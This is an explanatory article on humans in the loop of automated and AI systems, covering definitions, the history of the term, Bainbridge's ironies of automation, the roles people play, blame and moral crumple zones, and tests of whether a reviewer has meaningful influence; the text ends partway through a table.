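# Humans in the loop of AI systems: annotators, officials and what counts as meaningful influence

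## What is a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person whose actions are part of how a machine learning system learns or decides a case. The phrase covers a web user who picks out the traffic lights in an image puzzle, a worker paid to label photographs, a remote operator who steers a delivery robot across a road, and a judge who reads a computed risk score before passing sentence. Lawmakers and companies often present such a person as a safeguard. The protection this person provides depends on what they can see and change, which differs greatly among these four examples.

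### Two places for a person

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails and label each one "spam" or "not spam", the answer they want the model to give. The model contains many adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure runs the model on each of thousands or millions of emails, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label next time. The developers then test the model on labelled emails that they held back from training and, if it makes few enough errors, put it to use. The model computes a score for each new, unlabelled email, and if the score passes a threshold that the developers chose, the email goes to the junk folder.

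A model for the courts works the same way. The examples are past defendants, and the label is whether the police arrested each one again. For a new defendant, the model outputs a risk score, a number that predicts rearrest.

A person can influence the results of an AI system at two points. In the learning loop, someone supplies or corrects labels, which changes the model and so slightly changes every later output. One wrong label among a million hardly affects a spam filter, but it affects the filter for every user. In the decision loop, someone reads an output and accepts it or departs from it, which changes the outcome of that case but not the model. A judge who sets aside a risk score, for example, may greatly change the outcome for one defendant without affecting the next.

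Rahwan (2017) points out in *Society-in-the-Loop* that anyone who marks an email as spam is a human in the loop of a learning system. The click deals with that message and also gives the filter a new labelled example. This makes the user an annotator, meaning anyone, paid or unpaid, whose labels, ratings or corrections developers use to train or test a model.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase comes from control engineering. In a simple control loop, a thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Pilots did a similar job in early aircraft, which were unstable without their corrections. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a volume for NASA subtitled "Man in the Loop", describes how autopilots took over the stabilising and left the pilot as a systems manager. Engineers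 modelled the pilot in their equations as another component, with a gain (how strongly he responds to an error), a reaction delay of normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and terms for muscular lag and for how he adapts to the vehicle. Smith also identified a problem that persists today. A pilot can only take over a loop that he has been actively monitoring, and he may need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt his handling to it, which can be too long in an emergency.

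The other way to study the pilot was to put him in a simulator. This method is still called "human-in-the-loop simulation". ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation* gives the example of trainees learning to fly or control air traffic on a simulated system. Designers also use the method to find out how people would perform with a system that does not exist yet.

According to Rahwan, engineers later studied the human in the loop as supervisory control, in which an operator gives a computer occasional instructions while the computer runs the control loop. User interface designers took the idea from the engineers, and machine learning researchers then adopted it, first for the workers who label training data. The idea also entered law. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) explored the role of dignity in data protection rules on automated decisions, and *Humans in the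 Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites Ben Green's compilation of over forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government.

The user of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, now combines roles from these histories. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this user has to prevent accidental harm, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as the operator of a weapon does, and that developers may also use the user's clicks to train the model further.

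### In, on and out of the loop

The usual three-way division comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a human is *in* the loop if the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. A human is *on* the loop if the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. The human is *out of* the loop if the weapon needs no human input.

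South Korea began testing its SGR-1 sentry robot along its northern border in 2010. In normal use, the robot belonged to the first group because its sensors detected a person and alerted a command centre, where soldiers decided whether to fire. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is harder to classify. Its operator has a veto but, according to one account quoted in the report, only half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch therefore counted weapons with very limited supervision as "fully autonomous", whatever their formal design.

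Outside the military, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw the distinction in terms of cause. A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can stop or alter it. They illustrate this with two adjacent levels of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. If the operator has fallen asleep, nothing happens at level 5, but the computer goes ahead at level 6.

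An employee who has to click "approve" on every case, and does so without reading, is in the loop by this definition. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than such an employee. One person can also hold different positions for different decisions. In their example of an automated car, the driver confirms each lane change (in the loop) and can overrule the choice of route (on the loop). Emergency braking is too fast for the driver to correct, but the driver might be able to set its sensitivity in advance.

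### Where the loop begins and ends

All these definitions depend on knowing which process they describe, and Crootof and colleagues show how much this matters. They use a narrow working definition, in which a human in the loop is an individual who takes part in one particular decision made with an algorithm. This covers a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic program, a pilot who shares the flying with an autopilot, a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search halfway through, and a commander who declines to attack a recommended target. It also includes most people whom others would describe as "on" the loop. If a company lets software reject job applicants and nobody reviews the process or its results, its humans are "off" the loop.

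Crootof and colleagues count a person as in the loop even if that person is bad at the task or has no real chance of succeeding at it. Other scholars require "some degree of meaningful influence". Crootof and colleagues deliberately omit this requirement because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do what the law expects of them.

They then call this definition misleading. It matches how lawmakers tend to think, but it leaves out most of the people who shape the result. People choose the training data, pose the question that the system answers, and act on the output. For a self-driving lorry, those involved include the engineers who set its tolerance for risk, the haulage firm that requires drivers to use the software, and the city officials who decide on street signs. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) takes a similarly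 wide view, in which the loop covers requirements, design, development, deployment, use and governance.

The two definitions differ most clearly on annotators. A worker who labelled ten thousand images two years ago is in the loop under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, which requires taking part in a particular decision. However, if the broad definition puts humans in the loop of every system, the phrase doesn't distinguish one system from another, and a company could truthfully apply it to a product that no one supervises.

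Whether a system has a human in the loop depends on how its task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, taken from an earlier article by Jones. If the task is to move the car to the requested floor, a lift without an operator has no human in the loop. If the task includes deciding when to travel and to which floor, the same lift does have one, because the passenger makes most of those decisions and the machine only carries them out.

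The choice of loop is harmless with a lift, but it matters for a welfare office that uses a fraud score to pick which claimants to investigate. A caseworker is in the loop if it means deciding whether a claimant committed fraud, but possibly nobody is if it means deciding whose file the caseworker opens. Crootof and colleagues give a real example from the debate on weapons, in which the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed to define autonomy by the functions of selecting and attacking targets. That definition leaves out the people who build and train systems that only recommend targets, even though a recommendation can end in a death.

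### Is there a loop at all?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor for most systems because it conflates two senses. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending them information without expecting a response. The other sense is a control loop, which is a circuit. Their example is a 1978 diagram of remote-controlled undersea machines, in which signals flow from sensors to a controller, instructions flow back to the machine, and a human operator can form part of the path. They argue that deployed decision systems have no such return path, since the information comes from many sources and the outcome does not routinely go back to them. Describing these systems as loops suggests a degree of control that no one has demonstrated, which they call humanwashing, after greenwashing.

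They allow one exception, interactive machine learning, in which people correct a model's outputs and the corrections improve the model, so the path does return to where it began. But they add that such systems are far from being used in consequential settings, and that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight.

The objection seems right for a single decision, since a judge's sentence does not change the score that the judge read. It is less convincing over a longer period. Spam filters have learned from their users for years, and developers commonly train today's language models on human feedback, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Decisions also affect later data without anyone planning it. A defendant whom a judge keeps in prison has little chance of being rearrested, so the record cannot show whether a high score was correct. But the most important part of the argument is whether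 anyone can stop a bad decision, and feedback is no evidence of that. It is safest to use "decision loop" to name a place where a person acts, without implying that the decision feeds back into the system.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, propose a different name, "AI in the loop", for systems that support a person who makes the decision. They compare a video recommender with a medical assistant. Users can correct the recommender, but the software still picks the next video. In the medical case, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury and the program warns that the patient has diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or change it. Natarajan and colleagues call this AI in the loop because the physician decides and the treatment would go ahead without the program. They also want the two kinds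 of system tested differently. Accuracy may be enough to judge the recommender, but the medical system needs to be tested on patient outcomes.

Wilson and colleagues find this division of systems useful but reject an older rewording of the same kind, "computers in the loop", because it keeps the idea that the decision contains a loop. Sorting systems by who is in control is also difficult because control is hard to judge from a description. Natarajan and colleagues list fraud detection, where software flags transactions and humans confirm them, as a task for automation. If the confirmation is compulsory, Baum and Laux would call that human a gate. A judge with a risk score looks like the physician on paper, but only a study of actual decisions could establish whether the judge is in control in practice.

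### The people and their positions

It helps to ask what a person in the loop sees, what they can change, and when. The answers can differ even between two users of the same model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, found that what users can know, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how a company has deployed it, not only on the model. Timing alone can determine whether a person has any control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks its user only after an irreversible action, the user has been notified but has exercised no control.

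| Role | What the person sees | What the person can change | Before or during the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid user who marks spam or solves an image puzzle | One message or picture | One label among very many; with spam, also where that message goes | Before later decisions |
| Paid annotator | Items that the developer or the program selects, with instructions | Labels, and through them the model | Before |
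| Designer or engineer | Training data and test results | The data, the question the model answers, the threshold | Before |
| Remote operator behind a service sold as automatic | A live case, on a screen or through a camera | The outcome of that case | During |
| Supervisor on the loop, for example of warehouse robots | Dashboard figures and camera feeds | Whether a system that runs by default continues | During |
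| User who approves an AI agent's steps | The agent's request, and as much of its record as the interface displays | Whether the next step goes ahead | During, if the agent asks first |
| Official, such as a judge with a risk score | The score, the case file and often the person concerned | The decision in that case, but not the model | During |

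## What is the human there to do?

Designers have long decided which jobs to leave to people by comparing people with machines. The best-known comparison dates from 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. It contained eleven statements about who does what better, now known as Fitts's list, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. In shortened form:

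| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
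| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Designers who read the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful, writing that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build. The claims in the left-hand column have indeed become less certain. De Winter and Dodou note that by 2011 machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and that computers could also beat people at recognising faces under some conditions. Machines have advanced much further since.

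Fitts later came to doubt the exercise, calling it "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. He pointed out that anyone who understands exactly how a person performs a function should be able to build a machine that performs it at least as well. A list of human strengths is then largely a list of things that psychologists cannot yet explain.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Many AI policies follow the same reasoning. A lawmaker who worries that an algorithm is rigid or biased adds a flexible human to the process and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap.

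They accept that people and machines have different strengths, but they think it is a mistake to treat the combination as the sum of its parts, because a person and a machine working together can fail in ways that neither would alone. The display may omit something the person needs to know, or the machine may hand over control too late. The person may also slow the machine enough to lose the benefit of its speed, and still have no time to think.

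Their main example is the automated car. Software follows the curves of a motorway well but may not handle strange debris on the road, and people are good at improvising. The MABA-MABA solution is to give the driver control when debris appears, but people improvise poorly in the last fraction of a second before a crash, especially if they were not steering. American safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than one second before impact.

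Combining people and computers does sometimes work. Crootof and colleagues mention chess, in which teams of a human and a computer were, at least for a time, stronger than either alone. So they do not argue for taking people out of the loop, but want lawmakers to regulate the whole system and to say what they expect the person in it to do.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which functions people automate, not as a design method. Engineers have in fact automated routine tasks first and left diagnosis and planning to operators. Many critics prefer to discuss teamwork between people and machines, but de Winter and Dodou object that this doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function. Their defence is compatible with the warning about the trap, because the list may predict fairly well which tasks will be left to a person without guaranteeing that the person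 can do them. The 1951 report itself warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot could lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and it urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down.

### Why the leftover tasks are hard

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to remove him. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever he could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are arbitrary, but they generally amount to watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

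Stepping in takes physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only been monitoring may control the process like a novice, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. Yet he takes over when something has probably gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

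Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must respond quickly to a failure has much less information to act on.

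Watching is hard too. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't really solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

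A deeper difficulty with monitoring is that the designers installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, often by weighing more factors faster. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, only whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why anyone should rely on that judgement to tell which decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

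Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at stepping in. She suggested regular periods of manual control or, failing that, time on a simulator.

A judge who receives a risk score still decides every case, easy or hard, and so stays in practice. A caseworker who sees only the files that software could not settle is more like Bainbridge's control-room operator. Checking a score is hard for both, since neither can redo the calculation behind it in their head.

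Office work with AI may come to resemble work in a control room. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to workers who monitor AI agents and intervene when something goes wrong. According to *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* in The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly said its junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. The senior engineers presumably learned to judge code by writing a lot of it. If their juniors write much less, they may not develop the same judgment, which is the worry Bainbridge had about the next generation of operators.

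### Nine roles

Bainbridge's operator is there to keep the plant running properly. Laws and companies put people in the loop for many other reasons, often without stating them. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may play several at once.

The most obvious role is *corrective*. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and, if they did not respond, to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed, which is still a terrible error rate. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not cleanly measure the reviewers' effect.

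Correction can also mean fitting a sound general rule to an unusual case. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but a doctor would know that a Jehovah's Witness may refuse one. The person may also be there to correct bias, for example by checking the matches from a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with Black women than with White men.

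In a *resilience* role, a person limits the damage when the system breaks down, like a pilot who takes over from an autopilot that has put the plane into a dive. In an *interface* role, the person connects the system with its users. A tax adviser, for instance, enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result. Crootof and colleagues treat this as a borderline case, because such a person may only appear to be in the loop.

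People in a *friction* role slow the system down. Some websites require users to solve an image puzzle so that software can't complete transactions by itself. Regulators could slow high-speed share trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

A *justificatory* role is to give reasons for a decision. A prisoner denied parole may want an explanation, either to accept the decision or to contest it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them. The danger is that an official who does not know how the system reached its result makes up a plausible reason afterwards.

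The *dignitary* role rests on the idea that it is degrading for a machine to make an important decision about someone. In the strong version of this argument, the presence of a human decision-maker is itself a form of respect. In the weaker version, the decision-maker matters because they can do something for the individual, such as listen to their side of the story. Both versions apply only to decisions about people, so they give no reason to put a human in charge of shooting down an incoming missile.

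A person in an *accountability* role answers for the outcome, like a doctor who consults diagnostic software but makes the final decision. A *stand-in* is there to show that someone has done something about the risks of automation. A company might appoint a reviewer so that it can tell a regulator it has one, whether or not the reviewer ever changes anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. Finally, a *warm body* is there to preserve a job. A rule that requires a driver in every automated lorry protects drivers' employment even if they have nothing to do.

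### What an accuracy test can settle

Only the corrective role aims directly at better decisions, and even there "accurate" can be ambiguous, because a biased output may match the data perfectly and still reflect a pattern that society wants to change. The resilience and interface roles can also affect accuracy, but average accuracy over ordinary cases would largely miss the contribution of a pilot who prevents one crash in a career. The other six roles have different aims.

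Suppose an experiment finds that judges who see a risk score predict rearrest no better than the score does alone. That would be a good reason not to rely on judges to correct the score, but it would not settle whether a defendant should hear the reasons for a sentence from a person who can answer questions. Similarly, a test of trading profits would not show whether slowing the market down is worthwhile.

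Accuracy still matters when the human is there for another reason. If keeping a person in the process for dignity's sake leads to more wrongful refusals of benefits, claimants should know that before anyone calls it a protection. The conflict is sharpest when the human is a "warm body", kept in the process to preserve jobs, because a rule that saves doctors' jobs could injure patients. Crootof and colleagues add that professionals have an interest in presenting job protection as a way to catch errors. If the aim is to catch errors, a better algorithm might do that without the professionals.

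The roles also require different abilities. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons must understand how the system reached it but need not be able to change it. Someone who is there only to absorb legal liability needs neither ability, so it is not enough for a law to require "a human" without saying what for.

### Supplement, extend, compensate

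The nine roles describe purposes. A simpler classification is by how the person relates to the machine, but the literature uses the terms for this loosely. In *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish describes a common claim that robots will "supplement human work", which makes the person the main system and the machine the addition. The American Medical Association's phrase "augmented intelligence" does the same. The definitions here are therefore only working ones, and they treat the machine as the main system. A person *supplements* a system by adding a judgement to something that could run alone, *extends* it by enlarging what it can do, and *compensates* for it by making up for its failings. One way to tell these apart is to consider what would happen to the system if the person left.

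| Relation | What happens if the person leaves | Roles that mainly fit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement | The system still does its task, but something else of value is missing | Justificatory, dignitary, and accountability where the person has real authority |
| Extend | The system can no longer handle some tasks, cases or users | Interface, correction for unusual circumstances, most annotation |
| Compensate | The system keeps running and does more harm | Correction of errors and bias, resilience, friction |
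| None of these | The system's work stays the same | Stand-in, warm body, and accountability without authority |

Crootof and colleagues devised the nine roles for people who take part in particular decisions, so annotators are not among them. Most annotation extends a system. For example, a spam filter that learns from labelled emails could not have learned its task without them. But a worker who labels a released model's mistakes so that developers can train it to avoid them is compensating for its failings.

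Several other placements are debatable. An official who explains a decision could be compensating for a program that cannot produce explanations, and the doctor with the Jehovah's Witness could be correcting a plain defect in the software. The right placement depends on what the system was supposed to do. A lift, for example, has a human in the loop only if its task includes choosing the floor.

### Who takes the blame

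Making a human accountable for an automated system can leave them blamed for failures over which they had limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator nearest to such a failure to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed, bought or managed it.

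One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's primary cooling circuit. The automatic safety system shut the reactor down and started backup pumps within seconds. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water could not get through either, because someone had left other valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

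The operators faced many alarms and misleading instruments. According to Crootof and colleagues, the panel showed the jammed valve as closed, and no instrument measured whether water covered the core, so the operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted, although no deaths were directly attributable to the accident.

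Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error". The presidential commission that investigated it described systemic problems, but it too wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account leaves out everyone who put them in that position. Designers had built a control room that did not show the state of the reactor. Managers had kept the plant running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Regulators had paid too little attention to how plants maintained such valves.

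The case supports Elish's claim about public blame, since she relies mostly on news coverage and official reports, but it is weaker evidence about legal liability. Crootof and colleagues cite research showing that American judges regularly hold a human in the loop liable for robot accidents, instead of the people who made or deployed the robots. They also point out that manufacturers can take advantage of this. If a car returns control just before a crash, its maker can say that the driver was in charge.

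A serious reply is that without a responsible person, it may be too easy for everyone to blame the algorithm. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit or is injured by a machine needs somebody to hold to account, and officials may be tempted to delegate hard decisions to avoid being held accountable themselves. Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold the human in the loop responsible, provided they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

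The operators at Three Mile Island could switch off the pumps but lacked the information to know that they shouldn't. Blaming them gave the public someone to hold responsible but did not repair the control room. What a harmed person needs is also partly separate from who is to blame. Crootof and colleagues mention a Connecticut law on "electronic self-help", in which a company enforces its claims by remotely interfering with a customer's product. The law requires companies to publish the name and number of a person who can deal with complaints, so the customer can reach a human being while the company remains answerable for what it did.

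## When does a person's part count as meaningful influence?

The requirement that a human have "some degree of meaningful influence" comes from *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019). Crootof and colleagues left it out of their own definition. In the systems *Strange Loops* describes, a machine first sorts cases, and a human then has this influence over what happens in particular ones. The influence can be as strong as an override, a decision that departs from the machine's output, but it can also be weaker.

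A clerk who moves a file up the queue, or decides which files deserve more of the office's resources, has procedural influence. An official who grants or refuses a benefit has more influence, because that decision settles the outcome, and the official may also shape how the office justifies it. Both have some discretion over a decision with a concrete effect on somebody, and the person affected can be the one who has the discretion. *Strange Loops*, by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, mentions the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the pilots tried to override the software and were also among the people it endangered. The pilots seemed to be in the loop, and most of the paper is about such gaps between apparent and actual involvement.

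The definition does not specify how much influence is enough. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that a person can be more or less in the loop but set these degrees aside to keep their model simple.

### Does an annotator have meaningful influence?

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do not count the people who write the code, design the product or label the training data as humans in the loop. They agree that this work matters, but they want to know how a human in the loop affects specific people, and they find a definition that includes these workers too broad for that purpose.

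*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) challenges this exclusion with a thought experiment. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects a job applicant called April because a hiring program recommends rejecting her. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert has good reason to think it is not. He has full authority over April's application, so he is in the loop.

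Suppose we add to the story that the bias came from annotators who had rated earlier applicants. They never saw April's application, but their ratings did more to determine the outcome than Herbert did. Annotators' ratings help shape every case the system handles, even though the annotators don't decide any of them.

The two positions still differ. An annotator cannot respond to anything particular about April, and April cannot ask an annotator to reconsider. A single annotator's ratings may also have little effect, depending on how the developers combine labels. If a hundred annotators all followed an instruction to give lower ratings for gaps in employment, whoever wrote the instruction would have the most influence.

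So the exclusion makes sense if we are asking who could have decided April's case differently, but not if we are asking who shaped the decision. Any test of an annotator's influence has to look at a series of cases.

### Four things that get run together

People often mix up four things when they claim that a human is in the loop. The first is presence, which only means that a person takes part. The second is authority to override. The third is a causal effect on outcomes, meaning that some cases end differently because of the person. The fourth is an effect that responds to good reasons, so that the person changes the outcomes that ought to change and leaves the others alone.

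A small invented example shows how far these can come apart. A machine gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Three reviewers each see all 1,000 answers and may override any of them. Since there are only two possible answers, an override corrects a wrong answer and spoils a right one. The number of errors left is therefore

errors left = 100 − wrong answers overridden + right answers overridden

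Reviewer A approves everything, so all 100 errors remain. Reviewer B overrides 100 cases at random. Because one answer in ten is wrong, B will correct, on average, about 10 errors and create about 90 new ones. Reviewer C also overrides 100 cases, but corrects 70 errors and creates 30 new ones.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
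| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | about 10 | about 90 | about 180 |
| C | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60 |

All three are present and have the same authority. A has no effect on any outcome. B and C each have a 10% override rate and change the same number of outcomes, so a manager who counted only overrides could not tell them apart. But B leaves 80 more errors than the machine would have made alone, while C leaves 40 fewer.

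Unlike B's, C's overrides depend on whether the machine is wrong. C overrides 70% of the wrong answers and about 3% of the right ones, while B overrides about 10% of each. In a yes-or-no task, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

A fourth reviewer, D, works with a better machine, which is wrong in only 2 of 1,000 cases. D studies every case and overrides those two. If A worked with the same machine, A would override none, and their records would look almost the same. If a faulty update then made the machine wrong in 100 cases, D would catch most of the errors and A would catch none. D had this power before the update, although hardly anything in the record showed it. Override rates are therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's power, which depends on what the reviewer would do in cases that may never have come up.

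D may be rare in practice, since Bainbridge's operators lost their skill because they seldom had to step in. The example also assumes that every case has a right answer and that all errors are equally bad. Neither assumption holds in a benefits office, where wrongly refusing a claim may do far more harm than wrongly paying one.

### Signs of a rubber stamp

From the outside, A might look like a conscientious reviewer who happened to agree with the machine. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which the human is merely a rubber stamp, and he proposes seven criteria for recognising them. A system is more likely to be quasi-automated if the human operator:

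- has little time for the task
- has few qualifications for it
- carries heavy legal liability if something goes wrong
- gets little support, such as psychological help with disturbing material
- has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the operator
- lacks some of the relevant information
- lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever uses it.

Wagner drew on three cases, including partly automated cars and Facebook's content moderation. Drivers of these cars need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately, which is too long in most emergencies. Facebook's moderators had only a few seconds for each post, and software selected which posts they saw, partly by counting users' complaints.

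In the third case, border police receive leads from algorithms that analyse airline booking records and social media data to pick out possible criminals. Officers can in theory ignore a lead, but Wagner considers this highly unlikely, partly because the police also use searches to test whether the algorithm works, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. He bases this on conversations with people who know the field, not on search records, so his account is plausible but not measured. Some officers can also adjust the algorithm based on what searches find. These officers resemble annotators in that they have little influence over the current search but some over later ones.

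The criteria measure different things. Time, qualifications and information affect whether the operator *can* judge a case. Liability is a clue to why the company put the operator there, but heavy liability is suspicious only when the person has little power. A surgeon may carry heavy liability and have plenty of control, and Wagner thinks that people with more agency should accept more liability.

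An override rate is informative only alongside the machine's error rate. Two overrides in 1,000 cases are a bad sign if the machine made 100 errors, because at least 98 went uncorrected, but they may be exactly right if it made two. Under the seventh criterion, Wagner says that operators should change decisions regularly, and that if they only very rarely disagree with the machine, their agency is very probably insufficient. This makes reviewer D look like a rubber stamp and B, who overrides at random, look independent.

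### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It identifies four conditions a person needs to meet to reduce a risk reliably, and counts the person as effective if and only if they meet all four.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Some available action would make a relevant difference | The stop button is broken |
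| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when | The person cannot tell what state the system is in |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | A racist who oversees university admissions overrides high rankings of people of colour |

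Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an override that the rest of the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive option is still a real one, though in an office it can be hard to tell from a pseudo-option. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who are formally allowed to override outputs, but must file a report each time, may let a bad output stand if they think they could not explain the override well.

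The invented reviewer A would have the same 100 errors whether the cause was a disconnected button, too little information, exhaustion at the end of a shift, or a lack of interest in the work. We therefore can't tell from the error count alone which condition A fails to meet. The racist admissions reviewer shows why the fourth condition is necessary. That person's overrides follow a clear pattern, unlike B's random ones, but they are made for a bad reason.

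According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The racist reviewer is ineffective but fully to blame. A reviewer who lacked crucial information through no fault of their own, like the operators at Three Mile Island, is also ineffective but not to blame. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

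*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by its results instead. Oversight is effective if it "reduces occurrence and severity of harms", including harms that the human introduces by intervening. C passes this test easily and B fails it. But a test of results can credit a reviewer who was just lucky, and it would give D almost no credit in a year when little goes wrong. A test of conditions gives D fair credit, but somebody then has to judge what D knows and intends, which is much harder than counting errors. Baum and Laux combine the two approaches. Their overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, with the aim of substantially reducing the risks.

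People seem to notice when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how much power they have.

### What the machine asks

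Influence also depends on the form of the question the person is asked. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) analyse this using a tool from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the human is the oracle, though the answers may be wrong. Their analysis, like that of Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, excludes human input during training.

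Their central idea is the *real query*, a question on which something depends. If the program could reach exactly the same outputs whatever the human answered, the query isn't real. They do not count the ability to stop the program as an influence on its output. This gives three types of set-up, where *x* is the case, *g* is what the machine computes and *f* is the human's response:

| Type | Real queries | Result | Example: planning a car journey |
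|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | *g*(*x*), or nothing if the human stops it | The program offers one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | *f*(*g*(*x*)) | The program offers several routes and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without a fixed limit | Depends on a chain in which each answer can affect the next question | Driver and program work out the destination, timing and stops together |

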